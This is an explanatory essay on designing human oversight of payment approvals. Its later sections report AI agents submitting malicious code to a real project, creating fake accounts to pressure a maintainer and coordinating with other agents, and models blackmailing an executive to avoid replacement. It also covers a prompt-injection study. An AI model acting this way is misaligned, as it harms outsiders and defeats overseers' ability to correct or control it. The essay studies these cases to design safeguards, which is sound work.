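The Cleveland Clinic's telephone override and the pharmacist's call in Philadelphia both brought a second person into a doctor's decision. A company can do the same for its accounts manager's decisions. The benefit depends on what the company asks the second person to do and whether that person examines the evidence for themselves.

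### Joint approval, independent review and forced referral

Joint approval, also called the two-person rule, mainly helps prevent misuse. A manager who has invented a supplier can't pay it alone, and needs an accomplice or a colleague who signs without checking. Splitting the authority also makes it harder to extort a payment by threatening one person.

Independent review is meant to catch mistakes. A colleague examines the invoice from the beginning without knowing the manager's decision, and the company compares the two answers. The company can combine this with joint approval by paying only if both people approve.

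Forced referral suits decisions that the manager lacks the knowledge or authority to make. But only the payments specialist then judges the invoice, so nobody else will catch a careless mistake.

Companies can easily make the wrong choice between requiring a second person and referring the decision elsewhere. Suppose a company is worried about a new type of forgery and requires two managers in the same office to sign each invoice. If neither has been trained to recognise the forgery, the second signature adds little, and the company would do better to refer the invoices to somebody who has that training.

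### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose the manager and a colleague each miss 20% of bad requests, and a payment needs both of their approvals. The share of bad requests that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each person's miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when one person's mistakes don't help to predict the other's, and 1 when they always make the same mistakes. If the manager and the colleague each miss 20% of bad requests and their errors are independent, 4% of bad requests get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 12%, so the colleague misses 60% of the bad requests that got past the manager.

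Errors can correlate this strongly even if the two people never speak. Suppose two-thirds of forged invoices are so crude that everyone spots them, and the other third fool each reviewer 60% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all forgeries, and both miss 12%, because only the good forgeries fool either of them. To make their errors less correlated, the company would have to give one reviewer different evidence, for example by having them telephone the supplier.

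A second reviewer also blocks more sound requests. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of them and both must approve, the company refuses 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) when the errors are independent and about 7.4% when they have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors therefore reduce both the protection a second reviewer adds and the number of additional sound requests blocked.

In a month with 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, one reviewer with these error rates approves four bad requests and refuses 49 sound ones. Two independent reviewers approve about one bad request and refuse about 96 sound ones. Adding the second reviewer therefore prevents about three bad payments but blocks about 47 more sound ones.

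People may also take less care when they know somebody else is checking. Two reviewers do no better than one careful reviewer once each misses about 45% of bad requests if their errors are independent, or about 31% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A company can measure the correlation by sending the same planted requests to both people, but it needs many requests. Suppose each person misses 20 of 100 planted requests, and both miss 12 of the same ones. The 95% margin on that 12% is about plus or minus six percentage points. Even if the individual miss rates are exactly right, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

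### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check many medicines. In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy included step-by-step instructions and required the two nurses to check independently, without telling each other what they should find.

The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses checked independently for only 36 of these (1%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), they did what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. An auditor who counted double-checks without looking at whether they were independent would have reported 93.5% compliance.

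These checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. The nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. (The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for errors in timing.) The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete check. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of an error runs from 35% lower with a check to 21% higher. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, and the researchers estimated that the time spent on checks would cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

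The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a check. They asked for one on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so independence doesn't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they knew when they were unsure. Nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, so they may have made fewer errors because they were already working more carefully. Still, the result is a reason to let an accounts manager ask for a second opinion whenever they want one, as well as requiring it for certain payments.

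Other research doesn't settle whether double-checks prevent errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* agrees that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The evidence is consistent with both positions because hardly any studies have tested a reliably independent check.

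Nurses can also miss an error in something they are checking. In a small randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 14 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check missed planted errors, compared with 20 of 22 pairs who did not have to. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

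A check can also be too shallow to find anything. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 study that simulated giving opioids, reports that participants typically performed only one of the seven parts of the double-check. The most common part was checking the dose, which only 48% did. A company should therefore record which facts the second person checked, because a signature alone doesn't show whether they checked one fact or seven.

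Even if a second check prevents errors, it may not be worth the time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking, or one error avoided for about every 1,160 double-checks. If each double-check took 6.4 minutes, as in Sydney, avoiding one error would take about 124 hours of a nurse's time. That could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose but not for a vitamin. Similarly, a company might require two people to approve an €18,400 payment but only one for a €40 payment.

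### Bribery when two officials must agree

Laboratory experiments on bribery test how well joint approval prevents misuse, the problem it is best suited to prevent. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) recruited 192 people in Munich to play a game for real money. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the bribe could return a favour that cost the official four units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

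When one official decided alone, 25% of possible deals ended in corruption. When two officials both had to agree, the figure rose to 47% if each received as much as a single official would have, and to 42% if they split the bribe. If each had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have gone through.

The procedure helps explain the rise. Each official first answered privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answers and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and any remaining disagreement blocked the deal. Yet 73% of the initial disagreements about returning the favour ended in corruption when each official received the full amount, and 53% did when they split it. Schikora classified the 132 statements that officials sent each other. About 39% were arguments for cooperating with the briber to keep the money coming,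 and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

If the experimenter had counted only the private answers, both officials would have agreed to about 24% of the deals with full bribes and 22% with split ones. Those rates are close to the 25% for officials who decided alone, so most of the increase came after the officials saw each other's answers. This breakdown isn't exact, because a conversation in one round could affect a private answer in the next.

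*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption among groups than individuals, in both China and Germany. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) found that requiring two potential bribers to agree to pay made no difference when people played once, and reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) points out that Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch did not let the two people communicate, while the experiments that found more corruption did.

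Horten tested this difference directly with 177 people at the University of Passau. Two officials each decided whether to accept a bribe, and the bribe took effect only if both accepted.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both refused | 25% | 38% |

Without messages, the officials' decisions look independent, since two independent 50% chances give a joint chance of 25%. With messages, individual officials were hardly more willing to accept a bribe, but the correlation between their answers rose to nearly 0.6. Messaging made the officials agree more often, which makes joint approval less protective. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a student seminar paper and the participants played for snacks, but it is consistent with the larger experiments.

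In all these games, both decision-makers profited from the corrupt deal, but a colleague in the accounts department usually gains nothing when a fake supplier gets paid. The colleague may gain if the company rewards the whole team for clearing invoices quickly, so the second person should not share the first person's targets.

### Nuclear missiles and cockpits

The US military doesn't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Six of the missiles still carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Several teams were responsible for checking the missiles. Before take-off, a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed.

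These checks were not independent, because people assumed the teams before them had removed the warheads. A two-person rule couldn't help much either, because everyone believed the missiles were unarmed and the precautions for nuclear weapons didn't seem to apply. Similarly, a company that requires two people to approve payments to new accounts depends on its software to identify which accounts are new. If an AI agent has already saved the forged account in the supplier's record, the software may treat it as an existing account and require only one approval.

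In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Europe's aviation safety agency quickly recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually took their place. In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks, and in 2017 German airlines dropped the rule. They argued that it didn't make flights safer and that opening the cockpit door more often created a security risk.

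The flight attendant could see that a pilot was doing something alarming and open the door for the other one, but was not there to check the pilot's decisions, which most attendants couldn't have judged. Such crashes are so rare that nobody could measure whether the rule prevented any, so the airlines had to weigh its benefit against its risk without having measured either. A company with a two-person rule for payments is in a better position because it can test its reviewers with planted requests.

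### Reserving one answer for an expert

In US health insurance, a nurse often first decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. The nurse may approve the claim but must refer a likely denial to a physician. This is one-way authority, in which a person may give one answer alone but needs someone else for the opposite one. It protects patients from wrongful denials by someone without a physician's training and lets simple approvals go through quickly.

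In an accounts department, a manager could normally refuse any invoice alone but would need the finance director's agreement to approve one, because a wrongful approval could lose the company €18,400, while a wrongful refusal usually causes only a delay. If a delay could shut the factory, the company might want a second opinion on refusals too.

One-way authority saves the expert's time only if the reserved answer is uncommon. If a nurse reviews 1,000 claims and thinks 150 should be denied, the physician reviews only those 150. But if an accounts manager would approve 935 of 1,000 payment requests and only the finance director can give approval, the director has to review all 935 and may soon start approving them unread. The company should require the director's approval only for risky payments, such as large ones to accounts that have recently changed.

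The referral itself also primes the physician, who knows that the nurse expects a denial even if the nurse writes nothing. The company could hide the nurse's opinion by mixing in some of the 850 claims that the nurse approved, which nobody would otherwise check. The physician would need to review each claim before learning whether the nurse had approved it.

People may also change their first answer to avoid a referral. If referring a claim takes 20 minutes and approving it takes one, a nurse in a hurry may approve a doubtful claim. If referring is easier, the nurse may refer nearly everything. An auditor can look for either problem by comparing referral rates between people who handle similar cases and checking whether those rates change when the queue is long.

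A referral should also include what the first person knows. The payments specialist may be better at spotting forgeries, but the manager may be the only one who has spoken to the supplier. The manager can pass on who they called, the number they used and what that person said, while leaving out their own recommendation.

### The EU's two-person check on biometric identification

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check the output of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing, for example, faces in a camera image with a database. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

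Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to look for people it has banned, and the system matches a visitor to one of them. Two trained employees would have to confirm the match before the stadium could turn the visitor away because of it. This rule protects visitors from false matches, but it also sometimes lets in someone who is banned.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces are therefore not automatically exempt, and an auditor should ask which law provides the exception. The exception removes only the need for a second person, so the article's general requirements for human oversight still apply.

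The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, when the duties for this category of high-risk systems start, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review. Compliance documents from before the amendment may still give the old date.

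The Act does not specify how separate the two checks must be. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that discusses the rule. The preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Recording their separate checks automatically in the system's logs could be enough. The preamble also warns against unnecessary burdens or delays, but it does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

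In its non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency tells organisations to have a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people, but doesn't describe one (AESIA, 2025). An employee could watch a colleague confirm a match and then confirm it too 30 seconds later, and the log would look the same as it would for two careful checks.

Two employees who never talk may still make the same mistake, because both see the same blurred image next to the face that the system selected. The organisation could instead show the second employee the camera image with six similar faces from the database, without marking which one the system chose. If they picked a different face or none, the match would fail. This would take longer, but would reduce the influence of both the system and the first employee.

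AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. It limits this mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. In such a test, an organisation could give both employees the same false matches and count how many they both confirm.

### Who sees the first answer

The company should hide the manager's answer from the colleague until the colleague has recorded their own. It should also hide the manager's reasons and any recommendation from the AI agent, since these can prime the colleague just as a nurse can prime a checker by naming the drug. The colleague still needs to see the evidence, such as the invoice, the order and the supplier's record.

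Hiding the manager's answer doesn't work if the colleague receives only the requests that the manager approved, because the colleague can assume that each one has already been approved. In the month with 1,000 requests, a manager who misses 20% of bad requests and refuses 5% of sound ones approves 935. Sending the colleague all 1,000 adds only 65 reviews and prevents the colleague from making that assumption.

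The company can reduce correlated errors further by dividing the checks, so that each person has evidence the other lacks. The manager could compare the invoice with the order and confirm that the goods arrived, while the colleague calls the supplier on the old number to confirm the new bank account. But nobody then repeats either check, so a mistake about the delivery may go unnoticed. For the largest payments, both people could do both checks.

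### How to pick the second person

The manager should not choose who reviews their decision. Suppose two of ten authorised employees are willing to approve a fake invoice. If one of them can choose the reviewer, they will choose the other every time. If the software picks the reviewer at random from the remaining nine, the fraud succeeds only one time in nine.

Random selection protects the company less if people can keep trying. After ten attempts with a new random partner each time, the dishonest employee has about a 69% chance of having been paired with the accomplice. An AI agent could cause the same problem without an accomplice. If there is a 4% chance that two independent reviewers both miss a bad request, an agent that resubmits a refused payment to ten new pairs has about a 34% chance of getting it approved. The software should therefore recognise a resubmitted request and send it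 back to the people who refused it, unless the agent provides new evidence.

The second person also needs to be free to disagree. A junior clerk may hesitate to refuse a payment that their manager supports, especially if the manager can see who refused it. Someone from another team is a better choice if they understand invoices well enough to recognise a bad one. The software should also ensure that the two approvals come from different people, since one person may hold two accounts or know a colleague's password.

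### What happens when they disagree

When the two people disagree, a company can refuse the payment, make it, or ask a third person. The table applies the earlier error rates to 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, on the assumption that everyone's errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 4 | 49 | 1,000 |
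| Both must approve | 0.8 | 96 | 2,000 |
| Either may approve | 7.2 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 2.1 | 7 | 2,100 |

Asking a third person reduces both kinds of mistake compared with a single reviewer, and takes only about 100 more reviews than requiring both people to approve. It suits a company worried mainly about honest errors, but it is weaker against misuse, because a dishonest manager and a mistaken third person can outvote the colleague who spotted the fraud. If the company fears misuse, either person's refusal should stop the payment until somebody investigates.

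The two people could also discuss the disagreement. This can correct an honest mistake, such as when the manager knows that the supplier has moved to a new bank and the colleague doesn't. But in Schikora's experiment, most initial disagreements about returning the favour ended in corrupt deals once the officials had seen each other's answers. The company should keep both original answers, and anyone who changes theirs should record the new fact that persuaded them. If the person who refused usually gives in and rarely cites a new fact, the company should send disagreements to a third person instead.

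### How to staff the queue

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking. A company that adds a second review without adding staff can expect the same problems.

Suppose requests arrive at random, 12 an hour, and each of two reviewers can handle 12 an hour on average. If they share the requests, each receives six an hour. When review times vary randomly around their average, the average time from a request's arrival to its decision, in hours, is:

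1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The average time for one review is then 1 / (12 − 6) hours, or ten minutes. If both people must review every request, each receives 12 an hour, which leaves no spare capacity, and the queue keeps growing. If only a quarter of the requests need both people, each receives 7.5 an hour, and the average time for one review is about 13 minutes. A request that needs both reviews takes longer, because it waits for the slower one.

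If two reviewers are each available 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, both are available only 81% of the time. With three qualified reviewers, at least two are available about 97% of the time. The company should check availability separately for nights and holidays, because an AI agent can keep sending requests when most of the staff are at home.

An auditor can tell whether there are enough reviewers by comparing second reviews from busy and quiet hours. If the second person spends three minutes on an invoice on a quiet morning but 20 seconds when 30 are waiting, the two-person rule is effectively in force only when business is slow. The company could then hire another reviewer or require two people for fewer payments.

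## Removing choices that threats or deception could exploit

A second person can stop a careless or dishonest accounts manager, but a criminal may still coerce or deceive an honest, careful one into approving a bad payment. The criminal might threaten to publish the manager's medical records unless the €18,400 invoice is paid, in which case the manager knows that the payment is wrong. Or the criminal might send a convincing letter about the supplier's new bank, so that the manager believes the payment is right. The company can guard against both by removing the choice that the criminal wants the manager to make, but a rule that stops threats from working may do little against deception.

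### Schelling's argument about threats

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person can gain from having fewer choices, since in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". If the victim of a threat can't do what the attacker demands, the threat gains nothing, and carrying it out only brings the attacker trouble. For example, a threat can't make a manager pay a new account today if the manager has no way to do so.

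A restriction can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it and believes it before making the threat. In 1876, the James–Younger gang tried to rob a bank in Northfield, Minnesota. The acting cashier, Joseph Heywood, falsely told them that a time lock held the safe shut, and one of the robbers shot him dead. The robbers might not have believed him even if he had been telling the truth, so a company should publish its restriction in advance.

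Removing the overseer's choice also works only if the attacker has no easier target that the company wants to protect. If the overseer can't release the money but a payments specialist can, the attacker can threaten the specialist instead.

A short calculation shows how sure the attacker needs to be. A threat is worth making when:

(1 − u) × s × G > c

Here u is the attacker's confidence that the manager can't pay, and s is the chance that a manager who could pay would give in. G is the sum at stake, and c is what the threat costs the attacker, including the risk of arrest. If s is 50%, G is €18,400 and c is €2,000, the attacker gives up only when at least 78% sure that the manager can't pay. If another victim would bring in €3,000 after costs, the attacker switches to that victim once about 46% sure that the manager can't pay. This switch helps the company only if the other victim works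 elsewhere.

Someone who sends threats by email from abroad risks much less. If c is only €10, the attacker has to be 99.9% sure that the manager can't send the money before giving up. The restriction still protects the money, but the manager may still be threatened.

### Time-delay safes in banks and pharmacies

American banks began fitting time locks to their vaults in the 1870s, when gangs were forcing cashiers to open the vaults at night. Many pharmacies now keep narcotics in a time-delay safe, which stays shut for a set period after someone enters the correct combination, so a robber can't force the pharmacist to open it sooner.

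| Place | Robberies before | Robberies after |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, all pharmacies (required from 2015) | 36 in 2013/14 | 2 in 2016/17 |
| Calgary, all pharmacies (required from July 2022) | 89 in 2021 | 3 from January to 26 September 2023 |
| Indianapolis area, 158 CVS stores (fitted in 2015) | Not published | 70% fewer within a year |

The British Columbia figures come from Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented*, the Calgary figures from the regulator, Alberta College of Pharmacy, and the chain's own figure from CBS News. Most of Calgary's 58 pharmacy robberies in 2022 happened before the rule took effect on 1 July, according to the college's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023). The city's robbery rate was therefore about 60 a year or more just before the rule, and about four a year in 2023.

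These are before-and-after comparisons, and regulators tend to act after unusually bad years, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. If a few people commit many of the robberies, one arrest could also lower the count sharply. But neither explanation easily accounts for falls of about 95% in two provinces, seven years apart.

The safes also meet Schelling's conditions unusually well. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* explains that staff can't override the delay and that prominent signs tell people about it. Ontario bans override codes and keys, and its pharmacies post signs at their entrances, according to CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto*. An Edmonton detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy expected the safes to deter robbers once every pharmacy had one and the public knew about them.

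Universality also matters for judging the evidence. A fall in robberies at CVS alone could mean that robbers went to other pharmacies nearby. The Canadian figures rule that out because they cover every pharmacy in the area, but they don't show whether robbers turned to other kinds of shop. None of these figures include injuries. CBS News raised the worry that robbers might turn violent instead of waiting, and CVS did not answer it directly.

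### How restrictions work against threats and deception

A manager who is being threatened has good reason to welcome a rule that makes payment impossible, but one who has been deceived sees the rule as an obstacle to a legitimate payment and may ask colleagues to help get around it.

| Restriction | Against a threat | Against deception |
|---|---|---|
| A delay | Exposes an attacker who has to wait nearby, and gives the manager time to get help | Helps only if the manager or somebody else learns the truth in time |
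| A call-back to a known number | Works if somebody other than the manager makes the call | Exposes forged bank details |
| Split authority | Forces the attacker to threaten two people | Fails if the same forgery fools both |

A blackmailer can wait out a five-day delay at home, whereas a robber has to stand at the counter while a safe's timer runs. Against a blackmailer, the delay helps mainly by giving the manager time to tell someone. The company should make that safe, for example by promising not to discipline staff over the secret the blackmailer has found.

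A call-back is a separate check with the supplier, made using contact details that didn't come from the request. The phone number should come from a record that the AI agent can't edit. A manager under threat could falsely report that the supplier had confirmed the new account, so for large payments a colleague should call the supplier instead.

Some alarm systems accept a duress code, which looks normal to an attacker but alerts the police. A payment system could offer a similar code that displays an approval while holding the money. The code would not protect against deception, because a deceived manager has no reason to use it.

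### Delayed transfers and restricted accounts

Banks face deception on a large scale, because many fraud victims are tricked into making the payments themselves. Since 30 October 2024, British law has let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must tell the customer about the hold and cover any resulting interest or charges.

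It is hard to tell how much this law has reduced fraud. Three weeks before it took effect, another rule began requiring British banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud. That gave the banks a strong reason to improve all their checks, so a fall in losses after October 2024 can't be credited to the delays alone.

The value of delaying a payment depends on what happens during the delay. Suppose 5% of held payments are fraudulent, each would lose €18,400, and a quarter of the victims realise the truth during a one-day hold. The hold saves an average of €230 per held payment, so it is worthwhile if delaying a genuine payment costs less than about €242. A second day adds to the cost but saves more money only if more victims realise the truth that day. The bank can make discovery more likely by telephoning the customer or checking whether other people have reported the receiving account.

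Some scam victims don't believe their bank when it warns them. According to Singapore's government, victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of scam reports between January and September 2024. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts when they have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer. The person can't transfer money out, use cash machines or draw on credit, but can ask the police for access to money for living expenses. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The government presented these orders as a last resort for people whom nobody could persuade that they were being scammed.

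The order moves the decision from someone who trusts the scammer to someone who has never spoken to them. It also stays in force after the urgent deadline in the scammer's story has passed. Total losses would be a poor measure of its effect, because Singapore's scam losses had already fallen by 12.6% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, before the law took effect. It would be better to follow the people placed under restriction and count how many later agreed that they had been dealing with a scammer, and how many had been right that the payment was legitimate.

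A company could use a narrower restriction. If the security team has evidence that someone is deceiving the accounts manager about one supplier, it could suspend the manager's power to pay that supplier for a week without restricting the rest of the manager's work. The order should state the evidence and let the manager appeal to someone outside the security team.

### An AI agent that pressured a software maintainer

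The pressure on an overseer can also come from the AI. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested AI agents on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

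In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from the incidents, but judged that several had come close to causing it because human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

Like an overseer, the maintainer could approve or refuse an agent's work. Requiring approval from any two account holders would not have helped, because the agent could have created both accounts. A two-person rule needs a list of approvers whose identities somebody has checked, and the agent must not be able to add names to it.

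AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused its accounts. A company that has one AI agent review another's payments therefore can't assume that the two decide independently just because they run separately.

A central question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) was why the agent had submitted malicious code. During the test, it had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The AISI researchers replayed the incident without internet access, starting just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the summary that served as the agent's memory of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real.

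With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the test's rules. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

If an overseer asks an agent whether an action could hurt anyone, the agent may answer correctly and still take the action. Instructing an agent not to do something is also a much weaker safeguard than software that makes it impossible. A company that wants to stop its agent from contacting a manager's family, for example, should remove the agent's access to outside email.

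The agent's reasons were also slanted toward concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers suspect that training to complete tasks causes this bias, but their evidence is indirect. An overseer who reads only the agent's explanation could be misled even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

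In a wider test of 100 simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0% to 8%. Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the challenges were simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less than Mythos 5, were also much better at recognising that they were in a test of their conduct.

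When Mythos 5 did stop short, the reasons in its written reasoning were mostly practical barriers, while those in the reasoning of Anthropic's Opus 5 were mostly harm or the limits of the task. Removing an overseer's power could deter an agent that stops only at practical barriers. But it could also lead the agent to look for another route, so the company has to close the obvious routes at the same time.

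### Blackmail and an independent channel

A year earlier, Anthropic had tested a more direct kind of pressure in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

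The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict how often blackmail would occur in ordinary work. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

Blackmail could work here only because the executive could cancel the replacement. A company could apply Schelling's argument by requiring someone else to approve any cancellation, and telling the agent about this rule. The experiment didn't vary the executive's powers, so it doesn't show whether this would have reduced the blackmail. The company should still let the executive shut the agent down, because removing that power would give the agent what the blackmail was meant to obtain.

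Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested a different remedy in the same scenario, letting the agent report its concerns through a channel outside the executive's control. Using the channel guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Across ten models and 66,600 runs of the various set-ups, the channel cut the average rate of blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. Adding emails that reminded everyone of the company's rules lowered the rate to 0.85%.

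In the earlier formula, the channel gives the agent a better alternative to threatening the executive, as another victim would, but without hurting anyone. The executive's powers stay the same. The evidence comes from a single fictional situation, and even a rate of 1.21% would mean about 12 threats if 1,000 agents faced it. Still, the channel is less of a burden than taking powers away from every executive. It has to be genuine, though. If reviewers never read the reports, the company will be relying on agents not to find out.

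### People who trust a compromised agent

An outsider can also turn a company's agent against its users, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice. They gave 303 people, most of them frequent users of AI, three realistic tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent.

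The participants saw one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% reported noticing anything unusual or questionable, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted them at suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, but with either set of sizes, the difference between the notice and the alert is too large to be due to chance, while the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance.

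Even 25% probably overstates the protection. It includes people who answered "unsure", and people who notice something odd may not stop it. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened. Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much. People rated a medical task as the most dangerous of the nine in the study, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users, perhaps because they judged the quality of the agent's work without questioning how the agent had produced it.

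Familiarity can make people easier to deceive. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared human and AI chat partners who followed the same plan for winning a stranger's trust, as romance scammers do. Participants trusted the AI partners more, and 46% agreed to install an app when an AI partner asked, a much higher share than when a human partner asked. A pleasant correspondence with a supplier's new contact is therefore weak evidence that the contact is genuine.

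Warnings leave most people deceived, so a company needs checks that work when the overseer suspects nothing. Hossain and colleagues tested one alongside their approval screens. Their software records an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's description of them, and it traces which files contain restricted data. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. For the invoice, similar software could check whether the new account number came from the supplier's record or from yesterday's email.

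### Where the threat goes next

If the finance director is the only person who can approve a payment to a new account, a criminal has a reason to threaten the director. The restriction may still be an improvement, because the company can protect one director more easily than 20 managers. It doesn't help if the director is easier to reach than the managers or has more to hide.

The company could instead choose one of six senior staff at random after each request arrives, and keep the name secret until the decision is made. A criminal who threatens one of them in advance has only a one-in-six chance of picking the person who will decide. The AI agent shouldn't be able to see the name either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned AI to an employee who misuses authorised access, and an agent that handles a company's email may know its staff and procedures better than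 any outside criminal.

If nobody can shorten the delay on a payment, a criminal has no one to threaten into releasing the money early. In practice, a software administrator can often change the delay. The company could make any loosening of the rule wait as many days as a payment does, and let anyone with the authority tighten it immediately. Otherwise, a sign that says "nobody here can release this money" would be untrue, and a criminal who knew that could target the administrator.

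### Using a restriction to stop legitimate work

Some attackers want to stop a payment rather than cause one. Suppose a competitor emails the company 50 anonymous reports, each claiming that criminals have taken over a different supplier's bank account. If each report froze payments to that supplier for five days, and each day cost €300 in late fees and idle staff, the reports would cost the company €75,000. If a colleague could clear each report with a 20-minute call to the supplier's known number, clearing all 50 would take about 17 hours.

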